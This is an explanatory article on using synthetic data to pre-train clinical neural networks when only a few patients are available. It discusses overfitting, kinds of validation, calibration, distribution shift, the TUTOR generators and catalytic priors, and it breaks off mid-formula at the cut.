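# Pre-training neural networks on synthetic data for small clinical datasets, and how far the results carry over to real patients

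## Small patient datasets, pre-training and what it means to generalise

Pre-training on synthetic data is a way to build a medical neural network with data from only a few patients. Developers fit a distribution to that data, draw many artificial patients from it, and train the network on those before training it on the real ones. The first round is meant to give the network a reasonable starting point, so that it does not just memorise the few real cases in the second.

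A typical user would be a hospital that has records of a few dozen patients and wants a network that will work on new ones. *Relationship Between Medical Questionnaire and Influenza Rapid Test Positivity* (2021) describes a similar case, in which researchers used questionnaires from 96 patients to predict who would test positive on a rapid influenza test. An automated machine-learning program produced a 26-variable model in under 40 seconds, with an AUC of 0.980. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the model on other patients, because they had too few to set some aside, so the 0.980 does not measure how well it would work on new patients.

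### Why small datasets cause trouble

A neural network multiplies and adds its inputs in several layers, and training adjusts the multipliers, or weights. A small network for the influenza questionnaire, with 26 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, would have 12,901 adjustable numbers, or about 134 per patient. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the error on the patients in the table, and with so many to adjust, a great many settings will fit all 96 patients. If the four patients under thirty who had a cough but no headache all happened to test positive, the network could learn to predict a positive test from that combination, although the next such patient might well test negative.

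*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes an overfit model as one that does well on its training data but poorly on test data from the same distribution, because it relies partly on patterns that are in the training data only by chance.

*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems with small datasets, optimism and degradation. Optimism is the gap between a model's performance on its development data and its performance in the target population, meaning the patients on whom people will use it. Degradation is the gap, within the target population, between the performance of the fitted model and that of the model that unlimited data on the same predictors would have given. A careful test can estimate performance in the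 target population without optimism, but it doesn't reduce degradation because it doesn't improve the model. Pre-training is an attempt to reduce degradation.

Medicine has many datasets of this size. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of around 600 records for clinical training sets, with some as small as 20. The figure comes from earlier reviews, including *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which covered 62 cancer studies from 2019 and found a median of 647 patients and a range from 20 to 582,398. That review covered one specialty in one year and left out imaging studies, so it is only a rough guide to medicine as a whole. Some fields have far smaller datasets, such as brain-signal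 research, where 16 of the 30 studies in *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* (2026) had fewer than 50 patients.

Dhiman and colleagues also calculated the number of patients with the outcome per candidate predictor. The median was 8 for regression models and 1.7 for ensembles such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The ensembles should have had the higher number, because flexible methods typically need more data than regression, as *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) points out. Another review, *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (2025), calculated the minimum sample size that a plain regression would have needed in 17 machine-learning studies of cancer, and found that five of the studies met it.

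### Splitting the data, and training in two rounds

To avoid overestimating a network's performance, developers normally keep some patients' data out of training. They use the training set to set the weights and the validation set to make choices such as how many layers the network should have or when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate performance.

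All of this is harder when there are few patients. If the influenza researchers had kept back 18 of their 96 patients for a test, and six of those had influenza, one more missed case would have lowered the share of cases detected by 17 percentage points. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. The developer divides the data into five or ten equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once.

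A neural network ordinarily starts training from random weights. With pre-training, it is first trained on different data, and fine-tuning then trains it further on data from the real target patients. The pre-training data may come from outside the hospital or be synthetic, meaning that a model or simulator generated the records.

A prior is what a learning method assumes before it gets the target data. Before meeting a patient, a doctor already believes that fever makes influenza more likely, and three odd cases will not change that belief. A network with random weights does not encode this link between fever and influenza. Pre-training can supply it, and then acts as a prior in the Bayesian sense.

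The doctor's belief is based on many other patients, whereas a distribution fitted to 96 patients is based only on those. If they are unusual, the artificial patients will tend to be unusual in the same way. So it is not clear in advance whether a prior made from the same data can help, or which patients it would help.

### Four meanings of "it generalises"

A developer who reports that a model generalises could be claiming that it works on any of the following:

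- new recordings of the same people;
- new people from the same cohort;
- patients at another hospital;
- patients in later years.

People often confuse the first two. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with an invented example of four people, each recorded ten times. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the developer splits the recordings at random, the training and test data both include recordings of the same people, so the model reaches 100% accuracy by recognising individuals. If the developer splits by person, the slow healthy walker and the fast patient both resemble the wrong group, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

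The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest to tell apart six everyday activities from phone-sensor recordings. When they split the data by recording, the error was about 2% even with only two people. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with thirty. Almost half of the clinical studies they reviewed had split by recording.

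Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, found a similar gap in a much larger group of 7,412 people. The correlation between predicted and measured blood pressure was about 0.6 when they split the data by recording and 0.29 to 0.38 when they split it by person. Part of that gap may come from the number of recordings used, because the split by recording included every recording from each person and the split by person included at most six.

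Sometimes the first claim is the right one. A device that follows one patient's symptoms over several months only has to work for that patient. It then makes sense to split the data by time, training on the patient's earlier recordings and testing on the later ones.

To estimate how well a model will perform on new people from the same cohort, the data has to be split by person, and even then the estimate can be too high. A developer who tests twenty versions on the same held-out patients and keeps the best has used those patients to select the model, although the network never trained on them. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017) treats this reuse as the main weakness of splitting by person, and it is worst in small datasets.

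Internal validation means testing a model on new people from the same population. External validation means testing the finished model on real patients from a different place, period or population. Neither has much to do with the "validation set" above. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) divides external validation into geographical, temporal and domain validation. Domain validation means testing in a different clinical context, such as on children when the model was developed on adults.

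Success on one of these does not carry over to the next. The developers of CheXNet, a network that reads chest X-rays, first split their training and test data by image, then corrected this to a split by patient. Lasko and colleagues report that the corrected model still failed at other hospitals. They also describe a common pattern in which adding a second site's data to the training set restores performance at that site, but the model is close to random again at a third.

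Testing a model on later patients from the same hospital is usually an easier test than trying it at another hospital. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* (2026) used 7,864 cases from 2002 to 2021 for development and 4,441 from 2022 to 2025 for testing, all from one referral centre. The equipment, protocols and patient population stayed largely the same, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work elsewhere. Even a good result at another hospital shows only that the model works at that hospital. For this reason, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues against ever calling a model "externally valid" and recommends testing in many places and over time.

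### Measuring performance

Most measures in this field come from a table of counts. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. The model gives each patient a probability of having the disease, and the developer flags everyone whose probability is above some threshold.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
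| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of those patients it misses, 4 of 20, or 20%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, 72 of 80, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of those patients it does flag, 8 of 80, or 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate.

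Choosing the threshold is a medical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

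The AUC does not depend on a threshold. The patients in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one patient who has the disease and one who does not. If the model gives the sick patient the higher probability in 1,440 of those pairs, the AUC is 1,440 / 1,600 = 0.90.

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the predicted probabilities are useless. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC the same, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

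Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 50 patients a risk of 20%, about ten of them should turn out to have the disease. A common check fits the equation

logit(p) = α + β · logit(p̂)

where p̂ is the predicted risk, p is the actual risk and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. Overfit models tend to have a slope β below 1, which means that their predictions are too extreme. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, patients whom the model puts at 90% really have a risk of 75%, and those it puts at 10% have a risk of 25%. The AUC would show none of this. Only 11 of the 62 cancer studies in the review by Dhiman and colleagues reported calibration at all.

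### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the development cohort and the target population. The two can differ in the frequency of patient features x, written P(x), the frequency of the outcome y, written P(y), or the relation between features and outcome, written P(y|x). In practice, several of these usually differ at once.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a shift in features. A company trains a diabetes device on obese younger men, and doctors then use it on older men who are not obese. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the device must make predictions for patients who were rare or absent in its training data.

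Outcome frequency often differs between hospitals because they receive different patients. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of the 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant (46%), compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University (26%). The patients at Emory were also younger, so the distribution of features differed too.

A change in outcome frequency can make a model much less useful even when its sensitivity and specificity barely change. *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* (2025) describes a network that detects a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. Its specificity was 96.2% both in the training data and in a second dataset where only 1% of patients had the disease. But the share of flagged patients who had the disease fell from 96.8% in the first to 24.0% in the second. The developers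 had recalibrated the model and changed the threshold in between, but the fall was mainly due to the lower frequency of the disease. Even with the original sensitivity of 91.2%, a frequency of 1% would bring the share down to about 20%, because there are so many more healthy people to flag by mistake. Lasko and colleagues consider differences in outcome frequency easy to correct, at least for simple linear models.

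A change in the relation between features and outcome is harder to correct. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) considers what might happen when a model that predicts deterioration in cardiac patients moves from a Boston hospital to another site. If doctors at the new site intervene earlier, patients with the same measurements will deteriorate less often, and the model will overstate their risk. The relation can also change over time at one hospital. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) gives the example of hospital occupancy models, whose forecasts went wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic as high-risk admissions rose and people with milder illness stayed away. Reweighting the old records can't correct a change like this because those records contain the old relation, so developers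 need outcomes from the new patients.

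## Fitting a distribution to the patients and sampling labelled artificial ones

*TUTOR*, by Hassantabar, Terway and Jha at Princeton University, fits a probability distribution to a table of real records, samples artificial records from it, discards those that look contradictory, and labels the rest with a model trained on the real data.

They tested the framework on nine public datasets, and their group also used it in two medical systems. *CovidDeep* (Hassantabar, Stefano and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to detect COVID-19 from wearable sensors and a questionnaire. *MHDeep* (Hassantabar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to detect three mental disorders from a smartwatch and a phone. Both used 100,000 artificial records.

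### From patients to rows of numbers

TUTOR first turns every record into a row of numbers. Measurements such as blood pressure are already numbers, but a category with k possible values becomes k columns, with a 1 in the column for the record's value and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). For example, smoking status could become three columns (never, former, current), and a former smoker would get 0, 1, 0.

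The distributions below treat these columns as continuous, so an artificial patient may have the values 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2 in them. TUTOR applies the softmax function, which turns these values into shares of 53%, 29% and 18%, and records the patient as never having smoked. Hassantabar and colleagues warn that this step can produce wrong values when a feature has many categories and the dataset has few records.

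In CovidDeep, one row covers 15 seconds of one person's data. Three smartwatch signals, each read four times per second, give 180 features. Eleven yes/no answers about symptoms and health, one blood oxygen measurement and two blood pressure measurements bring the total to 194.

The training set came from 52 people and probably had around 9,400 rows, since the 18 people in the test set supplied 3,256 rows, or about 181 each. Those rows hold much less information than rows from 9,400 different patients would, because a person's answers, blood oxygen and blood pressure are the same in every row. For those 14 features, the training set has only 52 independent cases.

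### Three densities

TUTOR tries three ways of estimating a probability density, which describes how common each possible record is. In the formulas, x is a record with d features and n is the number of real records.

The simplest is the multivariate normal distribution:

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average record, and the covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. This density assumes that patients form one cluster around the average and that any relationships between features are linear.

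The covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free terms, which for 194 features is 18,915. If each of the 52 people had supplied one row, the estimated matrix would show no variation in at least 143 of its 194 directions, so its determinant |Σ| would be zero and the formula would not work. Using thousands of rows avoids this computational problem, but any pattern across people, such as whether those with a fever have lower blood oxygen, still has to be estimated from 52 cases.

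When data is scarce, Hassantabar and colleagues suggest setting all the covariances to zero. That leaves only 194 variances to estimate, but it makes the features independent. An artificial patient with chills is then no more likely to have a fever than one without, and a patient's skin temperature can jump every quarter of a second.

A single normal distribution also fails when there are two groups of patients. Suppose half have a resting heart rate around 60 and half around 100, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. The fitted distribution has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 20.6, so 37% of the artificial patients have a heart rate between 70 and 90, compared with about 2% of the real ones.

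A Gaussian mixture model can handle this case because it adds up C normal distributions:

p(x) = Σ_c π_c · N(x | μ_c, Σ_c)

Each component c has its own mean, covariance matrix and weight π_c, and the weights add up to 1. The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the mixture by assigning records to components using the current parameters, then recalculating the parameters from those assignments. It repeats both steps until the parameters stop changing.

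The mixture assumes that patients fall into a limited number of groups, each with a normal distribution. Estimating a separate, unrestricted covariance matrix for every group requires a lot of data. MHDeep has 2,325 features, so one such matrix would have about 2.7 million distinct terms, but its training sets contained at most 28 people. TUTOR therefore also tries simpler matrices, in which all groups share one matrix, each group has no covariances between features, or each group has the same variance in every direction. These need less data but describe the patients less accurately.

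Kernel density estimation does not assume any number of groups. It places a small bump K on every real record and averages them:

p(x) = 1/(n · h^d) · Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h)

TUTOR uses a normal distribution as the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Sampling from this density amounts to picking a real record at random and adding normal noise with standard deviation h to every feature. With 52 people and 100,000 samples, each person would give rise to about 1,900 artificial records on average.

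This method assumes that any record close to a real patient's is also plausible. If the noise scale h is near zero, the method amounts to resampling with replacement, which only repeats real records. If h is large, the noise blurs the relations between features. The noise is independent for each feature, so even a moderate h can make a smooth signal jagged.

### Choosing the settings and drawing the samples

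The number of components and the bandwidth can't be chosen by how well the density fits the training records. A kernel estimate would always fit best with h close to zero, since all the probability would then sit on those records. TUTOR instead chooses the settings λ that make the validation records most likely:

λ* = argmax_λ Σ log p(x | λ), summed over the validation records

This works if the validation records come from new people. CovidDeep splits its data by person, but its validation set has only 17 people, five of whom were infected without symptoms. If those five are unusual, the settings will suit them better than they suit other asymptomatic people.

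In *DOCTOR*, Li and Jha (2023) reused TUTOR's generator in a network that learns to detect several diseases one after another. They used the first 70% of each patient's data for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. The validation set therefore contains the same patients as the training set, so a density that fits those patients too closely can still score well.

They also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between two distributions, to choose between the mixture and the kernel estimate. They compared the artificial records with the training records, so a generator that copied the training records would have got a perfect score.

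MHDeep has a different weakness. After choosing the number of components, it refitted the mixture to the training and validation patients together. This provided more data for the fit, but it meant the artificial records contained information about the validation patients, whom MHDeep also used to select the final network. The network's validation accuracy may therefore be too high, although the test patients remained separate.

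Once the density is fitted, sampling takes little compute, so a developer can draw as many records as the network needs. Drawing 100,000 records instead of 1,000 represents the fitted density more precisely, but it doesn't bring that density any closer to the real population.

### Discarding contradictory records

The densities contain no medical knowledge, so sampling from them can produce impossible patients. To filter these out, TUTOR uses "semantic integrity classifiers". For each categorical feature, a random forest trained on the real data predicts the category from the record's continuous features. If the prediction differs from the sampled category, TUTOR discards the record.

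Hassantabar and colleagues give the example of an artificial patient with diabetes and a blood glucose of 120 mg/dL, which they consider too low for a diabetic. But many people with well-controlled diabetes have a glucose of 120, so this filter would remove a realistic patient.

The filter is strict because it allows only one category per feature for any set of measurements. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain temperature and heart rate have a cough. The forest predicts "no cough" for this group, so the filter discards every artificial patient in it with a cough. Each additional feature removes more records. If a table has eleven yes/no features and each matches its forest's prediction 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 31% of the records pass. The remaining records are more typical than real patients, which could be a problem for small subgroups.

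The filter can also miss real contradictions. Each forest uses only continuous features, so it does not directly compare one category with another. An artificial patient labelled both male and pregnant could pass if the continuous measurements were compatible with each label.

### Labels from a random forest

TUTOR uses a random forest to give each artificial patient a diagnosis, so doctors don't have to label all 100,000. It trains forests on the real training data, with different depths and ways of splitting, and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "fever, and blood oxygen below 94%, means infected", and the forest combines the results of many trees.

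Any mistakes the forest makes end up in the labels. On the nine public datasets, its accuracy on real test records ranged from 87.5% to 97.4%. If it were equally accurate on artificial records, between 2,600 and 12,500 of every 100,000 labels would be wrong.

These errors are worse than random ones, which would partly cancel out. In the previous section's example, four young influenza patients shared symptoms that went with a positive test only by chance. If the forest learns that combination as a rule, and the generator reproduces it at the same rate, about 4,200 of 100,000 artificial patients will have it. The forest will label all of them positive, so the network will be trained on the coincidence as if it were a consistent pattern.

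Giving each artificial record a single diagnosis also removes uncertainty. If 60% of patients with certain features have a disease, a forest that labels records this way will label all artificial patients with those features as sick. A network trained on those labels would learn a risk close to 100%.

Still, wrong labels did not always hurt TUTOR's final networks, since they also trained on real data. On a dataset for recognising six human activities, the forest was 87.5% accurate and an ordinary network was 93.2% accurate, but the best network that also used artificial records reached 94.2%. This was the smallest gain on any of the nine datasets. The largest was on a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures, where artificial records raised the network's accuracy from 89.4% to 95.6%, and the forest's accuracy was 97.4%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from imitating a good forest,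 although nine datasets are too few to be sure.

MHDeep instead labels artificial patients with whichever conventional classifier has the highest validation accuracy, and Li and Jha use the trained neural network itself. A generator can also treat the diagnosis as one more column and sample it together with the features, in which case any label errors come from the fitted density. None of these methods provides a new diagnosis, because nobody can examine an artificial patient. Engineers, by contrast, can calculate how an invented design would perform, and *GenPFN* (2026) describes adding such designs to the training data along with their evaluated results.

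### Other families of generators

TUTOR's densities are simple compared with most current generators. Achterberg, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *XGenBoost*, describe how the field moved from statistical methods such as copulas and Bayesian networks to neural ones, with diffusion models now leading. The main families work as follows:

- A Gaussian copula models the distribution of each feature separately, then links the features through a table of correlations. It copes well with skewed measurements, but 194 features still have 18,721 correlations.
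- A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between features that depend on each other. It samples the features with no incoming arrows first, then follows the arrows to the rest. Having few arrows saves data, but in a small dataset chance correlations can put them in the wrong places.
- Sequential trees generate one feature at a time. The first comes from its observed distribution, and decision trees then supply each later feature from the ones before it, so that p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on.
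- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One turns random noise into records and the other tries to tell these from real ones, and they train against each other.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each record into a distribution over a few hidden numbers and learns to reconstruct the record from them. New records come from sampling hidden numbers and decoding them.
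- A diffusion model adds noise to real records in many small steps and learns to reverse each step. It generates a record by starting from pure noise.

Categorical features are also a problem because, as Achterberg and colleagues point out, ordinary diffusion assumes smooth distributions and one-hot columns contain only zeros and ones. Their method adds normally distributed noise only to numerical features. For categorical features, it sometimes replaces the value with a random category and learns to undo the replacement.

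In *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) compared sequential trees, Bayesian networks, a GAN and a VAE on 13 health datasets. None was consistently best, so more recent methods are not always better.

### Why flexible generators overfit small datasets

A flexible generator can represent almost any distribution, including one that consists only of its training records. This is clearest in diffusion models, which are trained to estimate a real record from a noisy copy. The best possible solution for noise of size σ corresponds to a kernel density estimate on the training records with bandwidth σ. Generation reduces σ towards zero, where the kernel estimate contains only the training records.

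Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, apply a proof of this to TabSyn, which runs diffusion on the latent vectors of a VAE. With perfect training and perfect sampling, every latent vector it generated would be an exact copy of a real record's. Actual models copy less exactly because their networks are imperfect and the VAE's decoder adds some randomness.

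They also measured how much copying occurs in practice. They counted an artificial record as memorised if its distance to the nearest training record was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. On four public datasets, none of them medical, about 20% to 80% of TabSyn's artificial records were memorised, depending on the dataset. When they cut the training data to 0.1% of its original size, leaving a few dozen records at most, memorisation rose on all four.

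*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) found that a small subset of training records accounts for a disproportionate share of the copying. Generative models of medical images also copy training data, and *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion models reveal more of their training data than GANs do.

Developers can reduce copying by limiting the generator. Achterberg and colleagues randomly hide 10% of the numerical inputs at each step, which lowers memorisation without much loss of realism. Hiding more makes the samples more typical and less diverse.

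GANs have a different difficulty with small datasets, since they must train two networks on the same few records. Hassantabar and colleagues compared their densities with CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, and got higher accuracy with their densities in 15 of 17 comparisons. The largest differences were on breast cancer data. With 134 training records, TUTOR's network reached 95.0% and the network trained with CTGAN reached 86.9%, a difference of about 13 of the 160 test patients. With 174,300 records of forest cover, CTGAN was slightly ahead, at 91.5% to 91.3%. TUTOR had the advantage of choosing among three densities, but the results support using a simple generator when there are few patients.

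### Giving the generator a better starting point

Another option is to keep the flexible generator but start its training from better weights. Apellániz, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Inductive Bias for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation in Data-Scarce Scenarios*, tried this with a VAE and CTGAN on three public datasets, using 300 records from each. They fitted one generator, sampled a large artificial dataset from it, trained a second generator on that dataset, and then trained the second further on the 300 real records. TUTOR applies the same idea to the classifier.

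Three other methods used ten versions of the VAE, each trained from different random starting weights. The first averaged the results to get a starting point. The second pooled the artificial data from all ten versions, and the third, MAML, used that data to search for starting weights that adapt quickly to each version's data.

They measured the difference between artificial and real data with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They also trained a separate model on the artificial data and tested it on real data. The table shows their results for the VAE.

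| Dataset and measure | 300 records, random start | Pre-trained start | Averaged start | 10,000 records, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income: divergence | 0.420 | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| Census income: accuracy | 67.3% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| House prices: divergence | 0.919 | 0.877 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| House prices: squared error | 0.516 | 0.451 | 0.366 | 0.383 |
| Letter recognition: divergence | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.581 | 0.395 |
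| Letter recognition: accuracy | 41.0% | 39.4% | 38.5% | 65.1% |

On census income and house prices, a better starting point recovered much of what the generator lost from having only 300 records. On letter recognition, it made the artificial data more realistic overall but slightly less useful for telling the 26 letters apart. MAML did worse, and on house prices it increased the squared error from 0.516 to 0.686. CTGAN gained little from pre-training. On letters, its artificial data gave an accuracy of 3.9% without pre-training and 3.2% with it, compared with 3.8% for guessing.

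These starting weights all came from the same 300 records, so they may have made training more stable but could not correct for an unusual sample. Generators already trained on other data might do better. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) uses one such generator, TabPFN, a network pre-trained on many synthetic datasets.

A hospital with few patients would also struggle to find out whether its generator was any good, because a check on few records can make a generator look better than it is. Apellániz and colleagues normally trained the model that measures divergence on 7,500 real and 7,500 artificial records, then calculated the divergence from 1,000 more of each. When they used 100 of each for both steps, the measured divergence for census income fell from 0.420 to 0.113 for the generator with a random start, and from 0.182 to an almost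 perfect 0.001 for the pre-trained one.

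## How pre-training on the samples acts as a prior

Once the artificial patients have labels, TUTOR combines them with the real ones in two ways, which Hassantabar and colleagues call Scheme A and Scheme B. They describe both as ways of putting a prior on the network's weights.

### Two training schemes

Scheme A is ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning. TUTOR does this once with each of the three densities and keeps the network that performs best on the validation set. The artificial records affect the final network only by setting the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

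Scheme B trains two networks of the same shape, one on the real records and one on the artificial ones. A random forest labelled the artificial records, so the second network learns to imitate that forest. TUTOR then joins the outputs of the two networks, adds two layers and an output layer, and trains the combination on the real training set. The added layers learn how much to rely on each network. They may rely too much on the first network, because it has already fitted the same real records and so looks more accurate on them than it would on new patients. The combined network also has about twice as many weights as either network alone.

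TUTOR also changes the network's structure, in a step called grow-and-prune. It adds connections or duplicates the most active unit, removes the connections with the smallest weights, and trains the network a little more. After several rounds, it keeps the structure that did best on the validation set. A developer could apply this step to any network, even one trained without synthetic data.

### Results on nine public datasets

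In Hassantabar and colleagues' main results, TUTOR needs 5.9 times less data than ordinary fully connected networks and is 3.4% more accurate. Both figures include the effect of grow-and-prune. The table separates the steps and also gives the accuracy of the random forest that supplied the labels.

| Dataset | Training records | Ordinary network | Random forest alone | Best with synthetic data | After grow-and-prune |
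|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 348,600 | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Motor faults | 40,509 | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Heart arrhythmia | 22,628 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| ECG diagnosis | 8,730 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6,560 | 89.4% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| Twelve activities | 6,213 | 91.6% | 90.3% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Six activities | 5,881 | 93.2% | 87.5% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
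| DNA sequences | 1,400 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| Breast cancer | 404 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Average | | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

On average, the schemes that use synthetic data raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and grow-and-prune added another 1.0. Hassantabar and colleagues report the first gain as 2.6%, which is the relative increase. Without grow-and-prune, the reduction in data needed falls from 5.9-fold to 3.6-fold.

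Even the 2.4-point gain is slightly overstated, because the table reports the best test result from six combinations of scheme and density. The average gain over all six is 1.6 points. But the gain is consistent, since none of the 54 results was below the ordinary network's and only one was equal to it.

The ordinary network was a weak baseline. The random forest alone beat it on six datasets, tied on one, and was half a point more accurate on average. The best networks with synthetic data were 1.9 points more accurate than the forest on average and beat it on every dataset except seizures.

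Some of TUTOR's gain may come from imitating a good forest, which is known as distillation. But that can't be the whole explanation, because synthetic data also helped on both activity datasets, where the forest was worse than the ordinary network.

Hassantabar and colleagues also trained a small network only on 100,000 artificial records, which the best TUTOR network had labeled. It beat the ordinary network on six of the nine datasets, including breast cancer, where it reached 95.0%. It lost on three of the four largest datasets, including forest cover, where it trailed by 7.1 points. With that many real records, an ordinary network can learn details that the fitted density leaves out.

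They did not compare synthetic data with standard ways of limiting overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Another of their experiments suggests that the difference might be small. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations of them, to cut the number of features in the twelve-activity data to a third. An ordinary network trained without synthetic data then reached 93.7%, the same as the best result with synthetic data and all the features. On the six-activity data it also reached 93.7%, compared with 94.2% with synthetic data.

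### The empirical Bayes argument

Hassantabar and colleagues justify their schemes with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which arranges the unknowns in levels. In their model, X stands for the real records, λ for the settings of the density (such as the kernel bandwidth) and θ for the weights after pre-training. The data determines the settings and the settings shape the weights:

X → λ → θ

p(λ, θ | X) ∝ p(X | θ, λ) · p(θ | λ) · p(λ)

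On the right, p(λ) is the prior on the settings, p(θ | λ) is the distribution of the weights given those settings, and p(X | θ, λ) is the likelihood of the real records given both. A fully Bayesian analysis would fix p(λ) in advance. Empirical Bayes instead estimates λ from the data, as TUTOR does with its validation records. TUTOR then uses a single value of λ and a single set of weights, so it does not account for the uncertainty in either.

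Empirical Bayes is usually a way to learn from many related groups. Suppose a hospital had 2 complications in 20 operations, and other hospitals average 4%. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, explain that a prior of this kind is equivalent to a number of imaginary patients, κ. If μ is the rate among them and s is the number of events in n real patients, the estimate is

κ/(κ + n) · μ + n/(κ + n) · s/n

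If the other hospitals are similar enough to justify κ = 50, the estimate is 50/70 × 4% + 20/70 × 10% = 5.7%. The prior lowers the estimate from 10% because it adds information from the other hospitals.

The same is true of MAML, the method for finding adaptable starting weights described in the previous section. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018), which Hassantabar and colleagues cite, showed that MAML amounts to inference about parameters that many tasks share. TUTOR has only one task and one dataset, so it is like a hospital that knows nothing about other hospitals and uses its own 10% as μ. The formula then gives 10% for any κ, and raising κ increases only the apparent number of patients.

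A prior from the same data can change the estimate only if the generator or the labelling model simplifies that data, for example by smoothing it or leaving out some relationships.

### Catalytic priors

Statisticians have developed a method that makes this simplification explicit. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Catalytic Priors*, consider a developer who wants to fit a complex model f with parameters θ but has too few patients. The developer first fits a simpler model g to the real patients and samples M artificial ones from it, with features X* and outcomes Y*. The prior on θ is then

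π(θ) ∝ [ f(Y*₁ | X*₁, θ) · f(Y*₂ | X*₂, θ) · … · f(Y*_M | X*_M, θ) ]^(τ/M)

The product in brackets is the likelihood of the artificial patients, meaning how probable the complex model makes their outcomes. Without the exponent, they would count as M real patients. Raising the product to the power τ/M gives each artificial patient a weight of τ/M, so together they count as τ real patients. With τ = 24 and M = 400, each counts as 0.06 of a real patient. Drawing more artificial patients makes the prior less random without making it stronger.

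Huang and colleagues suggest setting τ to the number of parameters in the complex model and M to at least four times that number, with a minimum of 400. The developer then adds the artificial patients to the real table with their reduced weights and fits the complex model in the usual way.

The effect is to pull the complex model toward the simpler one. Li and Huang (2024), in *Bayesian Inference on Cox Regression Models Using Catalytic Prior Distributions*, show that with very many artificial patients, the most probable θ minimises

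−Σ log f(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, θ) + τ · E[ KL( g(· | X*), f(· | X*, θ) ) ]

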